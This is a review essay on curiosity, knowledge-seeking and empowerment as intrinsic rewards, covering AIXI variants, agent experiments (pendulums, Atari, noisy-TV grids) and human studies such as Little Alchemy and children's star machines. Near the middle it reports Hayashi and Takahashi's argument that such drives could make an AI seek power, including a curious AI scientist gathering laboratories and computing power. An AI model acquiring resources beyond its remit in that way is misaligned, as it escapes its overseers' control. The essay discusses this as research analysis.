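The entropy-seeker can choose the wrong action if the probabilities of its possible observations don't add up to 1. In an example from Leike and Hutter, there are two equally likely worlds and two actions. The first action reveals which world the agent is in, but nine times in ten the world ends before the agent sees anything. The second ends the world half the time and otherwise produces the same observation in both worlds. Without rescaling the probabilities, the first action scores 0.43 bits and the second 0.5, so the agent picks the one that can't teach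 it anything. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1 over the observations that could occur, the scores become 1 bit and 0.

Orseau and his co-authors proved that, in every computable deterministic world, both kinds of knowledge-seeker come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance by their own measure. The information-seeker also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI generally doesn't. That is probably the more valuable result for an agent that will later have to do something other than explore.

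These theorems describe what happens eventually. Unlike the bound for pure prediction, they don't give a number of observations. They also compare the agent with the best that is still possible from its current position. An agent at the bottom of a lift shaft meets the definition because it does as well as anyone could there. To avoid traps, the agent needs some reason to suspect them. Schmidhuber explicitly sets this danger aside in his case for building curiosity into machines, excluding the possibility that it will "kill the cat".

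Nobody can run these agents, because the list of programs is infinite and no procedure can tell in every case whether a program will ever produce its next output. Leike and Hutter prove that a policy within any chosen margin of the best knowledge-seeking one is "limit computable", meaning that some program's answers eventually settle on the right one, but the program never indicates when they have settled. For the exactly optimal policy they prove only a weaker bound, so it may not even be limit computable. Hutter's bounded version of AIXI runs in finite time and outperforms any agent limited to time $t$ and space $l$, but its computation grows as $t\cdot 2^l$. At $l=100$ bits, about the space that twelve letters take up, $2^l$ is already around 10³⁰.

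Tor Lattimore's BayesExp uses curiosity to pursue an ordinary reward. When the most information it could gain exceeds a threshold, the agent explores for a period. Otherwise, it takes one step to collect reward. The threshold falls over time, and the share of steps spent exploring shrinks towards zero. Lattimore proved that the agent's average shortfall from the best possible reward also goes to zero in any computable environment, deterministic or stochastic, provided that its effective horizon grows slowly enough. Discounting by a fixed γ meets this condition. Leike and Hutter built a limit-computable version of the same agent.

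### Learning a world and controlling it

Curiosity serves empowerment because an agent can't control an environment it doesn't understand. Suppose the visitor finds a panel with two buttons and two doors. The wiring is equally likely to be straight or swapped, and it doesn't change. Before she presses anything, each button is equally likely to open either door, so her empowerment is zero on the version that accounts for what she knows. After one press she knows the wiring, so her empowerment rises to 1 bit and she has nothing more to learn from the panel.

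| | Surprise, first try | Information gain, first try | Surprise, later tries | Empowerment once learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Stuck lever | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Panel with unknown wiring | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Information gain is the same for the lever and the panel, so an agent seeking only knowledge has no reason to study either one first, although an agent seeking control should start with the panel.

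The two aims can also conflict. Belikov's comparison shows that prediction error rewards the agent for the uncertainty that remains after it chooses an action, which empowerment subtracts. A prediction-error agent would be drawn to a panel with faulty wiring that an empowerment-seeking agent would avoid. The conflict is much milder for information gain, which shrinks as the agent learns, so a fault it already understands earns no reward.

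A reward for novelty, meaning states the agent has seldom visited, also differs from empowerment. On the open grid, the empowerment-seeker stopped as soon as it had 13 rooms within two steps. A novelty-seeker would have kept walking until it had seen the whole floor. Belikov describes novelty in terms of the variety of all the states an agent visits, and empowerment in terms of the variety of states it could reach next.

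### Attempts to combine the two

Active inference, a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience, has an objective with curiosity already in it. The agent picks the course of action with the lowest expected free energy, which Kiefer breaks down roughly as

$$\text{expected free energy}\approx-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(o)\big]-\text{information gain}$$

$P(o)$ is high for observations the agent prefers, such as a comfortable temperature. So the agent seeks both what it prefers and what it can learn from. If it has no preferences, it seeks only information gain. Kiefer notes an apparent conflict with empowerment, because active inference has agents avoid surprising observations, while empowerment favours a wide variety of observations. He points out that in practice the agent usually acts to confirm a fixed model of the world.

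Two agents can share most of their mathematics and still have different objectives. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) separated active inference into its learning method, approximations, action selection method and objective. They found that they could replace the objective with empowerment or knowledge-seeking and keep much of the rest.

Other researchers have looked for one objective that produces both drives. Danijar Hafner and colleagues showed in 2020 that information gain and empowerment can both follow from the single aim of bringing the agent and its world as close as possible to a target pattern of behaviour. Nicholas Rhinehart and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for reducing the variety of states it passes through, as estimated by its world model. An object out of sight could be doing almost anything, so the agent has to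 look for it, and a moving object adds variety, so the agent has reason to hold it still. This is a narrower kind of control than empowerment, because the agent gets no reward for keeping many options open.

The most direct approach is to add several rewards together. Belikov imagines an agent that edits pictures. If it were rewarded only for empowerment, it would fill them with random pixels, since it can choose each pixel and every choice is visible. He adds a reward for pictures in which one part helps to predict another, which rules out both noise and blank pages. The agent might then draw the same checkerboard every time, so he adds a reward for variety between pictures. Finally, he adds a penalty for each change, to stop the agent from switching one pixel back and forth. Belikov concedes that barcodes and repeated textures could still score well, and that the agent might cycle through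 a few such pictures for ever. Someone also has to set the weight of each reward, so the method again depends a good deal on the designer's judgement.

### Does universal AI maximise empowerment?

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) make the much stronger claim that an ideal reward-seeker like AIXI also maximises empowerment. Their argument starts from Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own behaviour instead of searching through every possible future as AIXI does. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies, written ζ, and gives more weight to those that have predicted its actions well. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward $Q$, assuming it will keep behaving as ζ predicts.

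Hayashi and Takahashi add a regularisation term, a penalty meant to keep ζ close to the optimal policy π*:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\left\{Q(h,a)-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}\right\}$$

Averaging the logarithm over the actions that π* would take gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies, which measures how much they differ and is zero when they are the same. The paper's abstract describes the term as an established part of Self-AIXI, but its appendix proposes it as an addition. Setting λ = 0 gives back the original agent.

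To calculate the term, the agent would need to know the optimal policy, which is what it is trying to learn. The term's sign is also doubtful. Suppose π* presses the left button 90% of the time and ζ gives each button 50%. With λ = 1, the term lowers the left button's score by 0.59 and raises the right button's by 1.61, which steers the agent away from the better choice. A negative λ would do what Hayashi and Takahashi intend, and their appendix uses both signs.

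The next step links the penalty to empowerment. Variational empowerment is the kind of estimate that Mohamed and Rezende calculate with their guesser. It equals the true information minus a penalty for the guesser's mistakes:

$$\text{estimate}=I(\text{actions};\text{outcome})-D(\text{true probabilities}\,\Vert\,\text{guesser's probabilities})$$

This part of the argument is standard. Hayashi and Takahashi then replace the true probabilities with π* and the guesser's probabilities with ζ. The penalty for bad guesses becomes the mismatch between the two policies, which is their regularisation term. The mismatch goes to zero as the agent learns, and they conclude that the agent has maximised its variational empowerment.

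The substitution is hard to accept because a guesser infers an action from its outcome, while a policy chooses the next action from the history. Over a single step, if the probability of each action after seeing the outcome is the same as the policy's probability before it, the outcome carries no information about the action. The mutual information is then zero, and so is the empowerment the equation was supposed to describe.

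The conclusion wouldn't follow even if the substitution were sound. When the penalty reaches zero, the estimate equals the true empowerment of the agent's current state, which may be low. Suppose the only reward in the building comes from sitting in a cell whose door locks permanently, and nothing the agent does inside has any effect. Once AIXI has learned this, it walks in. A successful Self-AIXI learns to do the same, the mismatch disappears, and the agent's two-step empowerment falls from 3.70 bits in the middle of the floor to zero. A term that vanishes as learning succeeds can affect how the agent learns, but it can't make the agent prefer control after it has finished learning. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its equations justify.

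Hayashi and Takahashi also argue that AIXI's planning has curiosity built in, because they can rewrite its rule for choosing actions as minimising expected free energy. AIXI seeks information only when it expects the information to bring more reward, and the results on its lack of exploration suggest that it often seeks too little.

Hayashi and Takahashi's claim about power-seeking follows from the same argument. They propose that the drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open can produce power-seeking directly, whereas the usual explanation is that agents gather power because it helps them collect reward later. They compare a region where the agent has many possible actions with one where it has few, and suppose that both give the same short-term reward. An agent that pursues only reward might have no preference between them, while one that seeks empowerment would choose the region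 with more actions.

For an agent whose designers gave it empowerment as a reward, this is true almost by definition. That doesn't show that AIXI has such a drive, and a patient reward-seeking agent might choose the same region for the reward it could collect there later. The paper reports no experiments, and it assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power and that its hypotheses already include the true world.

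These objections don't affect one of its warnings, which doesn't depend on any of the equations. Hayashi and Takahashi say their concern extends to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity. Such a system could run more experiments with more laboratories and computing power, so it would have a reason to acquire them even if it placed no value on control.

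## Experiments with agents that learn without a task reward

Nobody can run the ideal knowledge-seeking agents, so researchers have built simpler ones that approximate empowerment or curiosity and watched what they do without a task. Many learn to do things people would have asked for, such as balancing a pole or staying alive in a video game. Few of the studies measure whether the agents also learn from fewer observations.

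### Agents that seek empowerment

The Hertfordshire maze experiments of 2005 mostly mapped where empowerment is high. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, then applied the measure to a standard problem in control engineering, a pole hinged to a cart on a track. Engineers normally program the controller to keep the pole upright. This controller had no such goal and moved towards states with more empowerment. But it was given a model of the physics in advance, and it divided the possible positions and speeds into a finite set of states.

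Jung and colleagues tried three harder tasks without a finite set of states, at first still with known physics. One was a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build up speed. At each step the agent predicted where each of its five possible pushes would lead, scored each result by its three-step empowerment, and chose the push with the highest score. It swung the pendulum up and held it there, almost as directly as a controller that had been given the goal and calculated the best route. The agent probably favored the upright position because a small push near the top decides which way the pendulum goes, while the weak motor can do little when the pendulum hangs down.

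A simulated bicycle gave a similar result. The bicycle counts as fallen once it leans more than 12 degrees, and after that the agent's actions have no effect, so its empowerment is zero. The agent kept the bicycle up for the full 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and many of its failures began in positions from which no rider could have recovered.

In the third task, the agent controlled a simulated gymnast on a high bar who could bend only at the hips. The agent swung up into a handstand and stayed there. Full-strength pushes in either direction are too crude to hold a handstand, so Jung and colleagues added a "balance" action from a controller they had designed themselves. This action works only very close to the handstand, so the agent found its own way up but relied on their controller to balance.

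Jung and colleagues point out that all three tasks are about survival, in the sense that failure leaves the agent unable to do much. If the task were to hold the pendulum at a slant, empowerment would lead the agent to the wrong position. In a maze with an arbitrary goal, it leads the agent to a central spot with roughly the shortest average distance to a random goal. They compare this with a goalkeeper standing in the middle of the goal before a penalty. The central spot is a sensible place to wait, but the agent still has to find out where the goal is in the maze.

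Mohamed and Rezende got survival behaviour from agents that saw only the pixels of small grids, with a horizon of five steps. In one maze, lava spreads until it covers everything, and the agent must start again if the lava reaches it. The agent walled itself into a corridor with bricks. In another world, a locked door separated two rooms. Empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. An agent in a three-dimensional simulation learned to run away from a predator. For these changing worlds, the paper gives pictures of scores and paths but no success rates, so it is hard to tell how reliable the behaviour was.

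### Learning a set of skills

An agent can also seek control over its world through whole patterns of behaviour instead of single actions. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, gave an agent a random number at the start of each run and asked a second network to guess the number from the states the agent passed through. The agent's reward in each state was

$$r=\log_2 q(z\mid s)-\log_2 p(z)$$

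where $z$ is the number, $p(z)$ is the chance of drawing it, and $q(z\mid s)$ is the probability that the guesser gives it in state $s$. With six equally likely numbers, a state that gives the number away earns 2.58 bits, and a state that leaves the guesser no wiser earns nothing. The agent therefore learns to do something recognisably different for each number, and each of these behaviours is a skill. A further bonus for random actions pushes the skills apart, because an erratic skill has to stay well clear of the others to remain recognisable.

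Eysenbach and colleagues interpret this as raising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are skills. Their one departure from the definition is to draw every skill equally often instead of searching for the distribution that carries the most information. An earlier method learned that distribution and soon used only a handful of skills. It drew the skills that were already easy to recognise more often, so the others got little practice and never improved. Maximising over the distribution gives a good measure of what an agent can do, but it seems to be a bad way to choose which skills an untrained agent should practise.

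A simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at several speeds, do flips and fall over. A simulated ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. Some skills solved standard tasks the agent had never been given, such as balancing a pendulum. Running earns no more reward than falling over as long as the guesser can tell them apart, so a person still has to look through the skills and choose one.

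### Curiosity in video games

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, 48 of which were Atari games. They measured performance by game score but hid the score from the agents. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, since an agent can do well at some games just by trying to make them last.

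Agents that tried to predict every pixel of the screen did badly, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. Agents did better when they predicted a summary of the screen, produced either by a network with fixed random weights or by a network trained to work out which action the agent had taken. Belikov describes the second method as the remedy for noise. Agents that used it scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% for agents that used the random network.

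In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated and harder to predict as the game goes on. Losing brings back the original wall, which the agent has seen many times. A curious agent therefore has a reason to keep playing, and it collects points as it does. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the software running the game broke down. An agent trained on 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. at once discovered 11 levels.

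Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in games because designers keep players interested by putting new things where progress leads, so an agent that seeks novelty also tends to win. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, seeking novelty did not lead to winning, and the curious agents could do worse than random play. They failed to beat random play, which is a low standard, in at least a quarter of the Atari games. The results are good evidence that curiosity can produce skilled behaviour, but weaker evidence that it would do so in an environment that nobody had designed to be interesting.

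Curiosity helped most clearly when it was added to a rare task reward. Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it. With a curiosity reward added, they typically learned to reach it every time. In early tests on five Atari games with rare rewards, adding curiosity raised the score in four.

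### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues hadn't seen their agents get stuck on noise in the games, so they put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the reward consistently if the experiment ran long enough.

The television slowed both kinds of agent, including the kind whose summary was supposed to leave out things the agent couldn't affect. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, the agent could change the channel, so it could affect the screen. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this as giving the agent a "remote control".

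Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested a more direct remedy on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts on the boundary and takes 35,000 steps, while its world model learns to predict what each cell will show. Their reward is the current error minus an estimate of the error that will remain when the model has learned all it can:

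$$r=e_{\text{now}}-\hat{e}_{\text{final}}$$

The reward is the world model's error minus an estimate of the error that will remain. If the error at a random cell is 7.10 and the estimate is 7.07, the reward is only 0.03. At a learnable cell with an error of 4 and an estimate of 0.5, the reward is 3.5. A second network, the critic, supplies the estimate. It learns from the error left over after each update of the world model. It can learn quickly because it only has to learn how hard a cell is to predict, not what the cell shows. After about 400 steps, its estimates for the random cells were within 5% of the true noise level.

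The table gives the final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs. Random network distillation rewards an agent for failing to predict the output of a fixed random network, which works roughly as a reward for novelty. The version shown here takes the agent's position as input.

| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.114 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.588 |
| Fall in error after one update | 2.939 |
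| None (random walk) | 2.348 |
| Random network distillation | 2.220 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.858 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.736 |

A model that guessed halfway between black and white for every pixel would have an error of 7.07. The agent that sought prediction error did no better, so it had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half of its world. The agent rewarded for reducing its error did much better, but still worse than a random walk. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to judging the model's improvement from a single noisy observation.

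### Learning from fewer observations

The same experiment gives one of the clearer measures of learning per observation. With the critic, the world model's error fell below 3.0 after 13,400 steps, about 38% fewer than the 21,700 needed with random network distillation. The final error with the critic was about 21% lower than with a random walk. These are useful gains, though the agents explored a small grid with no walls, where a random walk does well. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method in larger environments.

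Even the best of these agents was slow compared with an agent that records each pattern it sees. Such an agent could walk past all 450 learnable cells in fewer than 500 steps. The neural network needs many more visits because each one changes its predictions only slightly. A better curiosity reward can send the agent to the right half of the grid, but it can't make the network learn more from what it sees there.

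Jung and colleagues found a much larger saving when they returned to the pendulum with an agent that had to learn the physics. It used empowerment as before, but treated unfamiliar actions optimistically. There are 125 possible sequences of three pushes, so empowerment can't exceed 6.97 bits. When the agent was completely uncertain about an action's result, it gave the action this maximum score. When it was confident, it used its own estimate, and in between it used a weighted average of the two. An estimate of 3 bits with uncertainty halfway up the scale gave a score of 4.98 bits. As its model improved, the agent explored less and pursued empowerment more.

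The empowerment agent settled into its final behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps each. RMAX, a standard algorithm that explores unfamiliar states and pursues an assigned goal, took between 23 and 165 episodes. The empowerment agent first reached the upright position after about 250 steps, and RMAX took more than ten times as long. But the two agents also had different world models. RMAX divided the possible states into a grid and had to visit every cell, so a finer grid took longer. The empowerment agent's model could generalise from a few examples to nearby states. RMAX also had to discover where its goal was, while the empowerment agent had no goal to find.

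The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the saving came from empowerment. RMAX's results varied by a factor of seven depending on how fine its grid was, so the choice of world model matters a great deal. The empowerment agent also performed somewhat worse in the end by the assigned measure. It probably saved time partly because the most empowered position happened to be the one the task called for, an advantage it would not have had if the task had been to hold the pendulum at a slant.

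Eysenbach and colleagues also tested whether learned skills speed up training on a task. They took the skill that scored best on the task and trained it further with the task's own reward. On all three simulated bodies they tried, this was faster than starting from scratch. However, their comparison leaves out the steps the agent had already spent learning its skills, on the assumption that this practice uses negligible resources or that many later tasks will benefit from it. That can be a fair assumption in a simulator, especially when a person has to judge each attempt at the task but the agent can practise alone. The comparison would have to include the practice steps for a robot that wears out or a scientist who pays for each experiment.

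Burda and colleagues also made no claim about how much the agent learned per observation when they trained on 2,048 copies of the Mario game. They plotted progress against the number of updates to the network, and each update used experience from all the copies. Their results show what an agent can learn from curiosity when experience is easy to collect.

### Unfamiliar worlds and designers' choices

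ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is closer to what people mean by efficient active learning, because its interactive environments come without instructions and the system has to find out what its actions do and what its goal is. At its release in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, after a later correction. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments.

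If empowerment and curiosity rewards were the main way to develop this ability, we would expect them to have produced a rise in scores like that. The scores don't show whether they did, since a system might have learned to explore from a curiosity reward, from practice on similar games with ordinary rewards, or from human writing about how to investigate things. The experiments with poles, mazes and Atari games don't help much either. None of them involved training a language model, so they leave open whether an exploration bonus would make such a model learn from fewer attempts.

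The experiments also depend on settings the designers chose. For each task, Jung and colleagues used the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect, and they set the noise level by trial and error. A researcher who adjusts these settings until the pendulum balances puts some knowledge of the goal into them, even though the goal is not part of the reward.

An agent's empowerment depends only on what it can do within the chosen horizon. Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. The score is higher on the square where a passenger is waiting and within two steps of it, because picking up the passenger gives the taxi new ways to change the world. Once the passenger is on board, the score is higher around the destination instead. These are the places a taxi driver should go, even though the formula doesn't include fares. But when the taxi is on the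 far side of the grid, the waiting passenger has no effect on its score.

Designers also decide what counts as part of the state. In *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi describe an agent that must move a can to a waste bin on a 10 by 10 grid, with a picking tool nearby. They define "object empowerment" as the agent's influence over the position of the can alone. The agent gets no credit for moving itself around, but it can get extra credit for fetching the tool, which lets it turn the can in one step instead of walking round it. The measure suits the task because Rasheed and colleagues already knew that the can's position was what mattered. They also add the measure to a task reward.

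Mohamed and Rezende avoided this choice by letting their agent work from everything on the screen. But their screens showed little except walls, boxes, bricks, a key and a few dangers, so nearly everything the agent saw was relevant. A camera in an ordinary kitchen would also pick up many irrelevant things, such as shadows and patterned curtains.

It is still uncertain whether these rewards would keep an agent learning in a richer world. Belikov uses insects and spiders as his standard. Bumblebees roll small balls without any reward. *Portia*, a hunting spider with around 100,000 neurons, lures other spiders by imitating the vibrations of a trapped insect, and can learn by trial and error to hunt a species it has never met. Belikov proposes experiments to test whether intrinsic rewards could produce this kind of learning.

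## Evidence on whether people seek empowerment

Like the ball-rolling bumblebees, people often do things for no reward, such as fiddling with a dimmer switch or playing a game that keeps no score. Salge and colleagues propose in their behavioural empowerment hypothesis that evolution produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal.

The evolutionary argument for empowerment starts from how little feedback natural selection gives. An animal leaves offspring or it doesn't, and that outcome doesn't show which of its thousands of choices made the difference. Animals couldn't evolve a reaction to every situation, but they could evolve a general sense of which situations are promising. Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no wine to open and haven't imagined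 their lives with and without it.

The hypothesis could be true in several ways. Evolution may have favoured separate drives, such as a wish for status or a liking for new things, because those drives tended to raise empowerment. People may also compute something like empowerment by estimating how many options a choice would leave them. Or they may value empowerment for its own sake and want options they never expect to use. Evidence for one of these claims needn't support the others. For example, an Othello player estimates how many moves she will have on later turns, but only because it helps her win.

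Salge and colleagues propose that organisms act "as if" they were maximising empowerment, without claiming that animals calculate it. They consider the evidence inconclusive and warn that the hypothesis may be too general to test until someone applies it to a particular case. One prediction is that the situations people prefer should tend to have high empowerment. People do generally prefer being rich, healthy and free to being poor, sick and imprisoned, but we would expect the same preferences from people who wanted money, health and freedom only for what they could do with them.

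### Little Alchemy

The largest study of human play, *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023), analysed about 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players to combine elements in the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements two at a time. For example, fire and earth make lava, and lava and sea make primordial soup. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations, about one in 75, make anything. The game gives no reward except the new elements.

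They scored each element by how many different elements a player could make from it in one further step. "Human" leads to 83 others, while "alien" leads only to a UFO. Players don't know the game's recipes in advance, so Brändle and colleagues estimated what they might expect, using neural networks that started from word meanings learned from Wikipedia and trained on part of the recipe list. The value of trying a combination is then

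$$V=P(\text{success})\sum_e P(e)\,n_e$$

where $P(e)$ is the probability that a successful combination makes element $e$, and $n_e$ is the number of elements that $e$ leads to.

This measure differs from the standard definition of empowerment because it counts outcomes without taking a logarithm. A combination with a 10% chance of making a human scores 8.3, and one that is certain to make an alien scores 1. The scores would be about 0.64 and 1 if they were measured in bits and "nothing new" counted as one more outcome, reversing the order.

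The main rival explanation was uncertainty, the idea that players try the elements they have used least. In this model, an element used eight times gets a third of the bonus of an unused one. Brändle and colleagues paired each combination that a player chose with a random one she could have tried, and calculated how well each model predicted the choice. The regression coefficient, which is larger when a model predicts choices more strongly, was 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty. The tendency to reuse recent elements had a much larger coefficient, 1.76, partly because the game leaves elements from a failed attempt in the play area. With this tendency in the analysis, the coefficient for empowerment was 0.40.

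Players may also just want their combinations to work, which is harder to rule out. A failed combination leads nowhere, so a player who only wants to succeed will also seem to seek empowerment. To separate the two, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failed choices only with other failures. Empowerment still predicted what players chose, but the coefficient was 0.08, and with millions of attempts even a weak effect is statistically clear. This analysis used the game's real recipes instead of the estimates, so its coefficient isn't exactly comparable with the earlier 0.38. Still, the drop suggests that much of the original effect came from players wanting to make something new, whatever it might lead to.

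The decision to keep playing may be better evidence that players enjoy having options. Players were more likely to continue if their last two attempts had produced elements with many uses (coefficient 0.41). The number of recent successes had a coefficient of −0.31. But a player trying to collect all 720 elements also has more reason to continue when she has just found an element that leads to many others.

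Brändle and colleagues then tested whether players rely on what they know about the world. They had 97 people play a smaller version of the game with familiar names and pictures, and 98 play a version with the same recipes but scrambled pictures and nonsense names. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 in the familiar version and −0.05 in the scrambled one, while the coefficient for uncertainty was 0.09 in both. This is good evidence that people can estimate what an element might lead to and use that estimate, but it doesn't show that they value options for their own sake. These participants earned money for making new elements, so choosing elements with many uses was also a way to earn more.

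Little Alchemy can't settle this, because players never use up their elements. Someone who makes a human can still make an alien on the next turn. Outside the game, people often have to give up options to get what they want, as when they spend money on a holiday.

### Other games and causal puzzles

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell writes that empowerment and related measures explain human behaviour better than task reward does, even in games with explicit scores. He cites *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020), in which Matusch, Ba and Hafner studied seven artificial agents in three Atari games and Minecraft. They measured how strongly entropy (here, the variety of what an agent sees), information gain and empowerment each correlated with the agents' similarity to human players. They concluded that entropy and information gain correlated with this similarity more strongly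 than task reward did, but did not conclude this about empowerment. The study therefore supports curiosity more than empowerment.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, got a different result. They had 26 children aged at least 8 and 24 adults play Crafter, a game like Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes, without telling them the aim or showing them a score. Players who made more progress, for example by building tools, also had higher entropy and empowerment. Information gain didn't correlate with progress in the same way. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy may be a better guide early in exploration and empowerment a better one later.

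They calculated empowerment from each player's experience and added it up over all the situations in the game. Anything a player hadn't tried counted as something she had little control over. So a player who gets further and learns more about what tools do tends to score higher, whether she wants control or just a better pickaxe. The weak result for information gain may also depend on how they measured it, since a player could score well by trying many actions that had no effect.

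Some of the children seem to have set themselves goals. Among the ten who talked to themselves often enough to analyse, those who spent more of that talk on goals, such as wanting to get some meat, also made more progress (correlation 0.8). Ten children is a very small sample, and Lidayan and colleagues call the finding preliminary. But players can have goals even when a game gives them no instructions, and the behavioural empowerment hypothesis is about what people do when they have no goals.

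Information gain did better in two experiments with explicit puzzles, reported in Dai and Gopnik's *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*. In the first, about 40 adults combined coloured objects to discover a hidden rule about when two objects would make a new one. In the second, 40 adults built objects from several features to work out which features set off a detector. The detector responded to a fully correct object 80% of the time and to other objects 20% of the time. The table gives odds ratios. A value of 1.49 means that an increase of one standard deviation in the measure multiplied the odds of a choice, or of a correct answer, by 1.49.

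| | Empowerment | Information gain | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule: choosing a test | 1.49 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| Hidden rule: correct answers later | 1.41 | 0.94 (not significant) | 0.99 (not significant) |
| Detector: choosing a test | 1.56 | 1.36 | 0.87 |
| Detector: correct answers later | 2.10 | 1.66 | 0.97 (not significant) |

Empowerment was the strongest predictor throughout, but the three measures together only marginally improved predictions of answers about the hidden rule. Tests with clear, distinct results also help people learn a rule, and Dai and Gopnik told participants to find the rule and offered bonuses. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to separate intrinsic motivation from the wish to do well.

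### Infants and children

If people are born with a drive for empowerment, it should appear before they have learned what control is good for. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, cite experiments from the 1970s in which Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from an infant's foot to a mobile. Infants as young as three months learned to kick to make it move. In related experiments, infants kept turning their heads to set off a mobile or lights even when they only glanced at the result. They smiled and cooed when they caused the movement, but not when it happened regardless of what they did. Rovee-Collier thought control itself had become the reward.

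Three-month-olds' kicking to move a mobile is probably the best evidence for an early drive towards something like empowerment, because infants that young can't have planned to use the mobile for anything. In a 2023 study that Yiu and colleagues also describe, infants alternated between kicking and lying still, which moves the mobile less than constant kicking but gives better evidence of what controls it. A drive for empowerment could explain this, but so could a desire to learn how the mobile works.

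Yiu and colleagues designed their own experiments to separate control from variety. They showed 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults three machines that made stars. The first always made stars of the same size, whichever slot a person used. The second made a large, medium or small star depending on the slot, and the third made stars of random sizes. Under the standard definition, the second machine gives its user log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of empowerment over size, and the other two give zero.

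The researchers then asked which machine each person would keep to make new things for work, and which they would keep to get more things to play with. For work, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the machine with controllable variety. For play, 59% of the adults still chose it, but only 31% of the children did, with their choices spread about evenly over the three machines. The children's choices for play fit the hypothesis poorly, because play is closer than work to having no specific goal. The children may have liked the random machine because it could still surprise them.

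In a second experiment, 66 children and 60 adults used two machines. One let them control the size of the stars while the brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. About 73% of the children and 80% of the adults picked the size machine to make bigger things, and most picked the brightness machine to make brighter ones. Because the two machines give equal empowerment, these choices show that people can find the kind of control a task needs, but not that they prefer more control.

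In *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, Brändle, Kessler and colleagues (2024) found that children playing Little Alchemy relied less on empowerment and more on uncertainty than adults did, and that the gap narrowed with age. A follow-up experiment indicated that the children used a different strategy, and didn't just have different ideas about which elements go together. Infants may therefore start out liking to make things happen, but only much later develop the habit of choosing things for what they might lead to, which looks more like a skill than an innate drive.

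### The dispute over innate drives

Cannell makes a much broader claim than any of these experiments could test. He derives people's drives for power, knowledge, status, curiosity and fun from empowerment. He argues that reproduction comes about 32 years after birth, or roughly 100 billion cycles of the brain's fastest rhythms, which is too far ahead for a brain to plan for directly. In his view, brains therefore evolved to mostly pursue empowerment, which is useful for almost any distant goal. The main exception he gives is sexual attraction, along with the related feelings of love and empathy that bind people to family and allies. He also thinks video games are fun because they offer concentrated empowerment.

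Some evidence links empowerment with fun. Lidayan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Melnikoff and colleagues that associates maximising empowerment with "flow", the feeling of being absorbed in an activity. But people also enjoy warm baths and sad songs, which are hard to explain as ways of gaining influence.

A commenter on Cannell's post objected that his claim could mean two things. Genes might make people want empowerment, so that they pursue status and fun after learning that these are useful. Or genes might make people want status and fun directly, because those wants empowered their ancestors. The commenter accepted the second account but rejected the idea that people learn to want fun as a means to empowerment, because people and animals do things out of curiosity or for fun long before they could know that it will empower them. On this view, people want to have fun and not to suffer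 as ends in themselves, and an AI that cared only about their empowerment would want different things for them than they want for themselves.

Cannell replied that evolution found various approximations to empowerment, including curiosity and fun, and that he had never meant that people learn a concept of empowerment and then act on it. He added, as a partial exception, that people quickly learn how useful things like money are, which he took as a sign that they also use more direct estimates of empowerment.

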